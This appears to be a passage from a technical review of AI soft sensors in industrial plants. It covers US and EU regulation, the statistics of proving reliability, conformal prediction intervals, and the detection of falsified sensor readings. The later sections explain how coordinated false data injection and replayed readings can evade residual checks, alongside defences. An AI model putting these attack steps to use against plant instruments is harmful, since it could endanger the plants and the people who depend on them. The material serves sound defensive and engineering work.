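CISA is less exact about how accurate a model must be. Its worked example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The fictional company wants 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs, and limits the load on its network to 80 percent of capacity. For accuracy, the company requires only that detection be "reliable" and false alarms "rare". It sets no maximum for missed failures, which an engineer would need before relying on the system.

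CISA acknowledges that international AI standards are written broadly for IT. It refers operators to three documents from the European standards body ETSI on the security of models and the data supply chain, and tells them to check how far these apply to their own plant. CISA's guidance states that it is voluntary and leaves existing legal duties unchanged.

*Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note dated April 7, outlines how the US standards agency NIST would adapt its general framework for AI risk to infrastructure. It lists several needs that office software rarely has, including deterministic behaviour (the same inputs always produce the same output) and graceful degradation (performance declines in a controlled way under bad conditions, while the system alerts its supervisors). The note also describes plant monitoring systems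 that detect when conditions leave the "verified regions of validity", the range in which the model has been shown to work.

That last idea would be valuable at the column, where engineers could record the range of feed flows, pressures and temperatures in their test data and have the controller ignore the estimate when conditions fall outside that range. Separate limits on each input would not be enough, because a high pressure and a low temperature may each appear in the test data without ever occurring together. The note does not propose a method for setting these limits or a standard of proof.

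As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have issued a draft of its *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*. The project page invites operators and suppliers to join a mailing list and discussion group. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of a separate Cyber AI Profile (NIST, 2025). It covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for cyber defence, and attacks that use AI, but it is not specific to industrial plants.

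### Which sensors the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union regulates AI through a binding law, the AI Act, which places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A sensor can fall into that category in two ways. Its AI can serve as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. It can also be a safety component of a product for which other EU law already requires an outside assessment.

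Refineries and chemical plants are not on the infrastructure list, so the column's soft sensor cannot count as high-risk by that route, however dangerous the column is. A similar model that estimates chlorine in a waterworks can count as high-risk that way. The product route might apply if the engineers put a learned model in the column's pressure trip, because EU law on pressure equipment covers devices that shut equipment down at a pressure limit.

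*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI that serves only the non-safety aspects of quality control, performance optimisation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The chlorine estimate therefore meets the definition if an error could send unsafe water to households, but not if it only helps the waterworks save chemicals.

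The boundary between high-risk systems and others is hard to find. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, classes an AI pressure sensor in a drinking water network as high-risk. It excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline because the existing safety systems still work independently. By that reasoning, a waterworks could keep its chlorine model out of the high-risk category by installing a separate analyser that stops the supply.

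Other examples are harder to reconcile. The Commission excludes a patrol robot in a heating plant because it can detect problems but cannot intervene, yet a pressure sensor cannot intervene either. It includes a model that finds anomalies in electricity grid data to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown, and excludes one that finds anomalies for a human operator to check, though a supplier could describe the same product either way. The Commission first published the accompanying *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) in May, before the new definition became law, so some examples may change.

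The EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk sensor to manage the sensor's risks throughout its life and to show that the training and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended use. The supplier must also document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and declare the system's accuracy. The Act explicitly requires protection against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model, threats for which IEC 62443 has no specific requirements. A utility that builds its own high-risk soft sensor takes on the supplier's duties.

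On the infrastructure route, suppliers assess their own systems. Under the amended Act, biometric systems are the only ones on the list of high-risk uses that can need an outside assessor. National authorities can inspect a sensor once it is on the market, but no independent assessor has to examine the supplier's evidence beforehand.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026 for infrastructure and a year later for products. The European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027 for infrastructure and August 2, 2028 for products because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

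A supplier that sells even one unit of a sensor before the relevant date may continue to sell the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. The regulation does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, suppliers have a reason not to retrain a model that drifts. Sensors intended for public authorities, which may include municipal waterworks, must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

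### Machinery and connected devices

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers the pumps and compressors around a distillation column and their safety components, such as a vibration monitor that stops a compressor before a bearing breaks. The column itself is not legally a machine because it has no driven moving parts. The regulation applies from January 20, 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the 2026 amendment.

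The regulation has special rules for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An outside body must assess them, even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety function in its risk assessment, and no later learning may change the settings in a way that creates a hazard. The system must also record data about its safety decisions, which must be kept for a year, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The wording leaves some doubt about whether these rules cover a model that finishes learning before sale, since its behaviour came from machine learning but no longer evolves.

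In July 2026 the EU also took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act.

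The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network, which includes nearly every smart sensor and any soft sensor on sale. A soft sensor that a refinery writes for its own use is outside the Act because the refinery never puts it on the market.

Manufacturers must assess the security risks of each product, sell it with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and list its software components. They must also supply security updates, normally for at least five years, though many plant instruments stay in service far longer. Manufacturers may assess an ordinary sensor's compliance themselves. The Act requires outside assessment only for certain more sensitive products, such as industrial firewalls.

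The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the Cyber Resilience Act's dates. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Their other main duties begin on December 11, 2027. A high-risk AI sensor that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

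The table compares the instruments as they stood in December 2026.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Evidence it demands | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator requires it | Risk assessment by zone, and proof of each device's security functions | The customer or a certification body | In use, with several parts under revision |
| CISA's principles | Nobody | Tests, logs and supplier disclosures, without numerical limits | The operator | Published December 2025 |
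| NIST's infrastructure profile | Nobody | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Concept note only |
| AI Act | Suppliers of high-risk AI and, to a lesser degree, its users | Data quality, accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight | The supplier for infrastructure; usually an outside body for products | High-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers of machines and safety components | Fixed limits on learned behaviour, and records of safety decisions | An outside body for self-evolving safety components | Applies from January 20, 2027 |
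| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected products | Security risk assessment, component list and updates | Usually the manufacturer | Reporting since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 |

### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

The case for relying on existing standards is that most attacks on an AI sensor would begin like attacks on any other device, with a stolen password or an open connection. Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, told the trade magazine Food Engineering that a company following ISA/IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI". That is plausible for intrusions through the plant's network, but much less convincing for a model that was trained on bad data before the supplier delivered it, or for one that drifts without any attacker.

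Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) are more worried, and argue in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it can guard against the risks. Nobody has to report whether they follow CISA's principles, so neither side can cite figures on how many plants do.

Binding rules have also caused problems in Europe. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments only provided more time. The EU conceded that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. A supplier that must prove its data "sufficiently representative", with no agreed test for this, may spend a great deal on documentation without learning much about its sensor.

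European trade unions object from the opposite side of the debate. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. They fear that moving machinery out of the AI Act will weaken protection against such failures, and argue that technical standards cannot create a duty that is not in the law. The immediate loss is smaller than they suggest, because the Act's high-risk rules for products would not apply before August 2028 anyway, and the Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving safety components start in January 2027. Their concern about the requirements the Commission will eventually write is harder to dismiss, since those requirements do not exist yet.

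Voluntary guidance probably works best where the operator itself suffers the consequences of a failure and can obtain the evidence it needs. A refinery has good reason to check a purity estimate because an error could spoil its product, and it has enough purchasing power to make a supplier disclose how it trained the model. A small waterworks may lack both the staff to request this information and the influence to obtain it, and its customers suffer if the estimate is wrong. For high-risk systems, the amended AI Act requires companies that supply models or components to agree in writing with the sensor's supplier on what information and technical access they will provide, whereas CISA can only advise operators to negotiate for such terms.

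## What theory says about proving reliability

Probability theory gives a figure for how much testing a sensor needs if it either works or fails each time it is needed. Neither the AI Act nor CISA's guidance specifies an amount.

### Counting failure-free demands

Suppose the distillation column's pressure trip fails on a fraction $p$ of demands, and that each demand is independent of the others. The trip then gets through $n$ demands in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The engineers want $n$ to be large enough that a trip with a PFD of $p$ or worse has at most a 5 percent chance of getting through all of them:

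$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For the column's SIL 2 target of 0.005, this gives 598 demands. The column needs its trip about once in ten years, so collecting them would take about 6,000 years, or 60 years at 100 identical columns. The number of demands is close to $3/p$, so a target ten times stricter takes about ten times as many.

One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 950 demands. Even a trip with a true PFD of 0.001, five times better than the column requires, has a 45 percent chance of failing at least once in 598 demands.

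The same calculation applies to the soft sensor if the engineers define a failure as, for example, an estimate more than 0.2 percentage points from the laboratory value. Even if a model had stayed within that limit for all 181 laboratory values from Slovnaft, the engineers could conclude only that its failure rate was below about 1.6 percent. Showing that the rate was below 0.5 percent would take 598 values, or six and a half years at one value every four days. Few soft sensors are likely to go that long without retraining, and the count should strictly start again after each retraining.

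The 95 percent means that a system worse than the target would pass the whole test at most 5 percent of the time, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains. It is not the probability that this particular trip meets its target. To get such a probability, an assessor has to use Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior (a judgement, made before the test, of how likely each possible PFD is) and update it with the results.

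### Why the strictest targets are out of reach

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made the Bayesian calculation for software that runs continuously. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a program which has run for $t_0$ hours without failure will run for another $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A controller that has run for a year without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another year and a 10 percent chance of lasting another nine years. Critical equipment on airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Establishing even a 50 percent chance of running a billion hours without failure would take a billion hours of failure-free testing, which is more than 100,000 years.

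Other evidence is of limited help. If a supplier's ten previous products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the next one has an 11 in 12 chance of doing so. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

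Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They calculated that testing for a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight would take an expected 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114,000 years with ten.

The column's trip is a much easier case, because its target of 0.005 is modest and it acts rarely. A function that acts continuously is harder to test. At SIL 2 it may have at most one dangerous failure per million hours, and showing this at 95 percent confidence takes about three million hours, or 340 years, of operation without a failure. A learned controller that also had to keep the column safe would face this requirement.

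Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, their estimate of a million years of testing falls to 16 days. They add that slow systems usually take longer per test, and that someone must decide whether each answer was right. Even if each simulated pressure rise on the column took ten minutes, the 598 demands would take only about 100 hours.

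Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the limit on how much reliability can be proved depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect, and that faster computers have moved it. They reject the fixed limit, such as a PFD of 0.0001, that others had often attributed to them. They are more critical of the standards, and find it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still cannot agree on how much reliability they can claim from following its recommended practices.

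### Testing with simulated demands

Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, used simulation to test a digital system at Idaho National Laboratory. The system controls an experimental water loop in a research reactor and shuts the reactor down when the loop's pressure, temperature or flow leaves its limits. It contains no learned model, but the method would suit one.

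The team took the 200 leading combinations of equipment failures that would require a shutdown from the reactor's existing risk analysis. They drew 10,000 cases from these combinations in proportion to each one's frequency, and varied the details at random, such as whether a valve took 15 or 45 seconds to close. A physical simulation then calculated the pressures, temperatures and flows for each case, and a computer fed these values to the real control hardware as electrical signals.

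The software did not fail in any of the 10,000 cases. Starting from a prior that treats every PFD between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the team estimated an average PFD of 0.0001, with a 95 percent upper bound of 0.0003. However, 45 shutdowns came later than the test allowed and 16 came too early. The team traced these to small inaccuracies in the modules that convert the electrical signals, and did not count them as software failures. Counting the late shutdowns as failures raises the average to 0.0046 and the upper bound to 0.006, which would miss the column's target. Leaving them out is defensible because the test's time limit was stricter than the system's own specification, but the result depends more on this decision than on the number of tests.

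Littlewood and Strigini expected this kind of doubt in 2011. Once tests are easy to run, confidence depends on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the software that judges the results can be trusted. The Idaho simulation, for example, only approximated the secondary cooling system. If engineers train a learned model on data from the same simulator they later use to test it, the model can also pass every test by learning the simulator's mistakes.

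### Starting from cautious beliefs

Engineers usually know something about a trip before they test it, because similar trips have a record. Using this knowledge can shorten the test, but a prior that is too favourable will produce a favourable result almost regardless of the data. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this risk. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior that gives the least favourable result among those that fit these beliefs.

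Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the simplest version. The assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that the PFD is no worse than an ambitious goal $\varepsilon$, and wants to know whether it meets the looser requirement $b$. In the worst case, a good trip is only just as good as $\varepsilon$ and a bad one only just misses $b$, which makes the two hard to tell apart. After $n$ failure-free demands, the confidence that the trip meets $b$ is then at least

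$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

For the column, $b$ is 0.005. If the engineers are 75 percent sure beforehand that the PFD is at most 0.001, they reach 95 percent confidence after 461 demands. If they are only 50 percent sure, they need 734.

Cautious assumptions can greatly increase the testing needed to show that software is reliable. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers an assessor who wants to be 99 percent sure that software will handle its next 46 demands. With a prior that treats every probability of failure on demand as equally likely, this takes 4,602 failure-free demands. If the assessor commits to only part of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, it takes between 39,000 and 47,000. For some sets of beliefs, no amount of later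 success is enough after a single failure.

All these figures assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao show that when an assessor doubts this assumption, each success raises confidence at first, but after enough successes confidence starts to fall. It falls because a longer perfect record is stronger evidence of a faulty test. Even a very good trip should fail eventually, whereas a test that keeps repeating the same easy case, or a checker that overlooks failures, can produce successes forever.

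If the trip might be free of faults, confidence levels off instead of falling. Suppose the engineers are 70 percent sure that the trip's logic is faultless, but see a 10 percent chance that the simulated demands are too similar. By Salako and Zhao's formula, no number of successes can guarantee them more than about 88 percent confidence. Varying the simulated demands, with fast and slow pressure rises and different causes, would help more than running more of the same.

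The records must also distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a self-driving car's safety monitor whose log shows that it failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A plant has the same problem if it records "trip malfunction" without saying whether the trip shut off the steam needlessly or failed to shut it off.

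### What a second sensor buys

Engineers can calculate the effect of redundancy for random hardware faults. Suppose the trip's pressure transmitter develops dangerous hidden faults at a rate $\lambda$ of one per million hours, and technicians test it once a year, so that $T$ is 8,760 hours. Its PFD is

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2} = \frac{10^{-6} \times 8760}{2} \approx 0.0044$$

A second transmitter can be added to the trip so that either one can shut off the steam. The trip then loses its pressure measurement only when both have failed. If they fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time $t$ after the last test is about $(\lambda t)^2$, which averages $(\lambda T)^2/3$, or 0.000026, over the year. The second transmitter would seem to make the measurement 170 times more reliable.

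The two transmitters share a design, a maintenance crew and perhaps a pressure line, so some faults will disable both. Engineers describe this with a common-cause fraction $\beta$, the share of dangerous faults that affect both transmitters at once:

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\left[(1-\beta)\lambda T\right]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}$$

The first term covers separate faults that happen to coincide, and the second covers shared ones.

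| Common-cause fraction $\beta$ | PFD of the two transmitters | Improvement over one transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000026 | 170 times |
| 0.05 | 0.00024 | 18 times |
| 0.1 | 0.00046 | 9.5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.0022 | 2 times |
| 1 | 0.0044 | None |

At a $\beta$ of 0.1, shared faults account for about 95 percent of the remaining PFD, so a third transmitter would help little. A separate pressure line or a different make of transmitter could help a good deal. The second transmitter also adds false trips, since either one can stop the column. A two-out-of-three vote avoids most of these false trips and gives a PFD of about 0.0005.

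These calculations cover only the sensor part of the trip, but the target of 0.005 applies to the whole trip. A single transmitter uses 0.0044 of that, leaving only 0.0006 for the logic and the steam valve. With two transmitters, the logic and valve can together fail about as often as the original transmitter did, and the trip will still meet the target. If the valve alone fails more often than that, adding sensors will not bring the trip within the target.

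Redundancy does much less for learned models. Suppose a plant relies on a camera model to detect leaks and stop the feed, and the model misses one leak in 100. A second copy that receives the same image misses the same leaks, so the PFD stays at 0.01. A second camera protects against a dirty lens or a dead power supply, but not against a kind of leak that was missing from the training data. In the formula, $\beta$ is close to 1 for the model's own errors.

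Two different models are more reliable together than two copies of the same model, but usually less reliable than they would be if they failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain in their 1993 paper that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose 5 percent of leaks are hard to see, and each model misses a fifth of those and none of the rest. Each model then misses 1 percent of all leaks. Independent models would both miss one leak in 10,000, but these two both miss one in 500.

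Experiments with ordinary software support this. Butler and Finelli describe one by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

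Testing a pair of versions does not easily show whether they fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the failure rate of a three-version system several hundredfold.

### Intervals with a guaranteed hit rate

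The probability of failure on demand (PFD) suits a trip, which either works or fails, but a purity estimate is always slightly wrong, so the operator needs to know how large the error might be. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to calculate an interval that contains the true value with a chosen frequency. It works with any model, including a neural network that nobody can interpret.

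Suppose the engineers compare the column's soft sensor with ten laboratory values that they did not use to train it. In percentage points, the estimate minus the laboratory value is

+0.01, −0.02, +0.03, −0.04, +0.05, −0.06, +0.07, −0.09, +0.11, −0.14.

The largest error, ignoring the sign, is 0.14. If the next error comes from the same conditions as these ten, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all eleven. It therefore has a 1 in 11 chance of being the largest, and at least a 10 in 11 chance, or 91 percent, of being no larger than 0.14. When the soft sensor reads 99.50 percent purity, the engineers can state an interval from 99.36 to 99.64. If the buyer requires 99.40, the interval includes values that are too low, and the operator has reason to send a sample to the laboratory.

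In general, for $n$ past errors and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the half-width of the interval is the error at position $k$ when they are sorted from smallest to largest:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. If $k$ is larger than $n$, there are too few errors to support the claim. A 95 percent interval needs at least 19 errors, which take 76 days to collect if the laboratory produces one value every four days. A 99.5 percent interval needs 199 errors, which take more than two years to collect.

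The guarantee holds only on average. An interval that is right 95 percent of the time could be right on every sample from normal running and wrong on every sample from start-up, if start-ups supply 5 percent of the samples. The guarantee also averages over the different sets of past errors that the engineers could have collected. With only ten errors, there is about an 11 percent chance that the true hit rate of their particular interval is below 80 percent.

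The calculation relies on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past errors and the next one is equally likely. Drift violates this assumption. Suppose fouling makes the soft sensor read 0.10 points too high. The ten errors above would become +0.11, +0.08, +0.13, +0.06, +0.15, +0.04, +0.17, +0.01, +0.21 and −0.04. Three exceed 0.14, so the hit rate falls from 91 percent to roughly 70. With a shift of 0.20 points, seven of the ten would exceed 0.14, and the interval on the operator's screen would still look the same.

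Using the soft sensor to control the steam valve can also violate the assumption. The engineers may have collected the errors while operators ran the column by hand. Once the controller acts on the sensor's estimates, errors in those estimates change the steam flow, which changes the conditions in which later errors arise.

Adaptive versions of the method respond to misses. After each laboratory value, the software updates the miss rate that it uses to calculate the next interval:

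$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the engineers' target miss rate, $m_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and widens the next interval, while a hit narrows it slightly. If $\alpha_t$ falls to zero, the interval covers every possible purity and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ stays within fixed bounds. The misses therefore cannot exceed the intended number by more than a fixed amount, however the process drifts. With a target of 10 percent, a starting value of 0.1 and a step of 0.05, that amount is three. In a year with 91 laboratory values, the intervals would miss at most 12 times.

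This restores the long-run hit rate but gives no assurance about the next estimate. The misses may cluster when the feed changes, which is when the operator most needs the interval. The method updates only from laboratory values, so it cannot adapt in the four days between samples, and if the laboratory is wrong, it adapts to the wrong value. It also doesn't correct the estimate, so a controller that relies on a biased soft sensor still holds the column at the wrong purity.

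## What theory says about detecting false readings

A laboratory sample every four days is a slow way to find a wrong reading. Engineers can check a plant's instruments against each other much more often, because physical laws connect the quantities the instruments measure. A model of the plant predicts each reading from the others, and the difference between the reading and the prediction is the residual. A large residual means something is wrong with an instrument, the model or the plant.

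### Three meters and one balance

Suppose the distillation column has flow meters on its feed $F$, its top product $D$ and its bottom product $B$. While the column runs steadily, the amount of liquid inside stays the same, so

$$F = D + B$$

The true flows are 100, 40 and 60 tonnes an hour. Each meter has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 tonnes an hour, which gives the imbalance $F - D - B$ a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3} \times 0.5$, or about 0.87. The engineers set the alarm at three times that, 2.6 tonnes an hour. If the software checks the balance hourly, random error alone causes a false alarm about once every two weeks.

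| Readings (tonnes an hour) | Feed | Top | Bottom | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No meter altered | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Bottom lowered by 10 | 100 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Feed and bottom lowered by 10 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Top lowered and bottom raised by 10 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0 |

An attacker who changes only the bottom reading breaks the balance and triggers the alarm. The alarm does not show which meter is false, because the same three readings could also come from a feed meter that reads 10 too high or a top meter that reads 10 too low.

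A coordinated change to two meter readings can leave the flow balance intact. If the feed and bottom readings both fall by 10, the column seems to be processing less. Slovnaft's formula divides the reboiler heat by the feed flow, so a soft sensor of that kind would overestimate the heat per tonne and therefore the purity. The controller would then cut the steam, and the plant would ship impure product even though its flow readings still balanced.

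Authenticating the readings from any two of the three meters prevents this. If the plant can be certain of the feed and top readings, for example, the bottom flow must be 100 − 40 = 60, and any false bottom reading breaks the balance. Authenticating one meter is not enough. If only the feed meter is secure, the attacker can still lower the top reading and raise the bottom one by the same amount. If only the bottom meter is secure, the attacker can raise the feed and top readings by the same amount.

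Security has to cover the instrument itself, because a meter that someone has recalibrated to give false readings will still attach valid digital signatures to them.

### Which meters to protect

The same reasoning works for a plant with hundreds of instruments. Engineers write the readings $z$ as

$$z = Hx + e$$

where $x$ holds the unknown quantities, $e$ the measurement errors, and $H$ is a matrix that describes how each reading depends on the unknowns. On the column, $x$ is the top and bottom flows, and $H$ has three rows, one per meter. Software finds the values $\hat{x}$ that fit all the readings best and raises an alarm if the residuals $z - H\hat{x}$ are too large overall. When the bottom reading alone is 10 too low, the best fit puts the flows at 96.7, 43.3 and 53.3, and all three meters have a residual of the same size, 3.3.

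Electricity grids use this check to estimate conditions across the network. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, which expands their conference paper of 2009, proved that an attacker can get round it. If the attacker picks any false shift $c$ in the unknown quantities and adds $Hc$ to the readings, the plant receives

$$z + Hc = H(x + c) + e$$

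The false readings are exactly those that untouched meters would give if the true state were $x + c$. The estimate moves by $c$, the predicted readings move by $Hc$, and the residuals stay the same. A stricter alarm limit does not help, because it would reject the false readings only when it would also have rejected the true ones.

With $m$ meters and $n$ unknowns, such a change always exists once the attacker controls more than $m - n$ meters. For the column, that means any two of the three. In a larger system, fewer meters may be enough. If the column had two meters on each stream, any five would be enough, but so would some sets of four, such as both meters on the feed and both on the bottom. In a standard test model of a grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that ten were enough in most cases to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount.

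The attacker also has to know $H$. This is difficult for a grid, because the network's configuration changes with daily maintenance and the details are normally available only in the control centre. $H$ is much easier to work out for a column, since the mass balance never changes and any chemical engineer can write it down.

The defence follows from the same algebra. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. Such a set has as many meters as there are unknowns, and the plant can calculate every unknown from their readings. The column has two unknown flows, so it needs two secure meters, however many others it has.

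A large grid may have several hundred unknowns, and securing that many meters is expensive. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) shows how to protect only the quantities that matter most. It proves that a set of secure meters protects a quantity exactly when the plant can calculate that quantity from those meters alone. If only the bottom flow were critical, one secure meter on the bottom stream would be enough, whereas one on the feed would protect neither product flow. Finding the cheapest set for a 300-node grid can take days of computing, but the paper's approximate method finds a nearly optimal one in seconds. A plant that secures its meters in random order may leave many quantities exposed until the work is nearly finished.

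Another approach is to encode readings before they leave the instrument. Trevizan and Reno of Sandia National Laboratories propose doing this for every vulnerable measurement, which would expose false data that fit the plant model no matter how many readings the attacker can alter. They demonstrated the method in a simulation.

### How many false sensors a plant can tolerate

An operator who detects a false reading knows to stop trusting the instruments. Keeping the plant running also requires working out its true state despite the false readings, which is harder than detecting them.

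Suppose four thermometers measure the same liquid. If one gives a false reading, the other three agree and the plant can ignore the false one. If two are false and agree with each other, two thermometers might show 90 degrees and the other two 100, and the readings alone can't show which pair is right. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that no method can guarantee recovery of the true state once half the sensors are false, even when the sensors measure different quantities and the plant tracks them over time. Almost all linear systems can tolerate any number of false sensors below half, provided the plant collects enough successive readings. Outside knowledge can still identify the true readings when half the sensors are false, for example if the operator knows that one pair of thermometers is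 secure.

Some sensor arrangements cannot correct false readings even when fewer than half the sensors are false. To correct $q$ false sensors from a single set of readings, any two different states of the plant must differ in more than $2q$ readings. On the column, product flows of 40 and 60 give the same feed reading as flows of 50 and 50, so the two states differ in only two readings. The balance therefore cannot correct even one false meter out of three.

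Following the readings over time can help the software identify a false meter. If a change in one product flow affects the other and the feed in a known way a few minutes later, two different histories of the column may differ on all three meters. When they do, one false meter can't make one history look like the other, and the software can identify which meter is false.

Finding the false sensors is computationally hard in general, because the search may have to try every combination. This hardly matters for a small unit like Slovnaft's, whose eleven candidate inputs have only 2,048 combinations. For larger systems, Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster calculation that minimises the total discrepancy instead of the number of suspect sensors, though it may correct fewer false sensors. They also show that engineers can often raise the number of correctable sensors to the maximum by adjusting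 the local controller, without making its control worse, as long as that controller receives true readings.

The proofs assume an accurate linear model, no ordinary measurement noise, and an attacker who keeps to the same sensors. The noise assumption matters most in practice, because with noise a small falsification looks like an ordinary error. An intruder may also exceed the limit of half the sensors by getting into one network device and reaching all the sensors connected to it.

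### Replayed readings and secret test signals

An attacker who records the column's readings during steady operation and replays them later does not need to know $H$, because the recorded flows were real and still balance. Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli (2014) point out in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* that such readings are statistically correct and can pass ordinary detectors. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) reports that the Stuxnet attack on a uranium enrichment plant replayed 21 seconds of readings in a loop. A time stamp inside each signed reading would expose a replay of readings recorded on the network, but not a replay inside the instrument before it signs them.

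One defence is for the controller to add a small random signal, called a watermark, to its normal command. The attacker cannot predict this signal, and the software checks the readings for the plant's response to it. If the attacker replays recorded readings, they contain the response to an earlier watermark, or to none.

On the column, the controller could raise or lower the steam a little every ten minutes, according to a secret random sequence $s_k$ of +1 and −1. Suppose each change moves the bottom temperature by 0.1 degrees, while other causes move it at random with a standard deviation of 0.3. After $N$ changes, the software calculates

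$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} s_k\,\Delta T_k$$

where $\Delta T_k$ is the temperature's deviation from its usual value. With live readings, $C$ is close to 0.1, and with a replay it is close to zero. Its random error shrinks as $0.3/\sqrt{N}$, so with an alarm limit of 0.05 the software needs about 100 changes, or 16 hours, to keep both false alarms and missed replays at 5 percent.

Doubling the temperature change to 0.2 degrees cuts this to 25 changes, or about four hours. It also makes control worse, because the larger signal increases the variance of the bottom temperature by 44 percent, compared with 11 percent for the smaller one. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) treats this trade-off as an optimisation in which the plant gives up some control performance for a higher probability of detection. Even four hours is far too slow to prevent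 overpressure, so the plant still relies on the separate trip for that. A watermark is better suited to exposing slower harm, such as theft or a gradual loss of quality.

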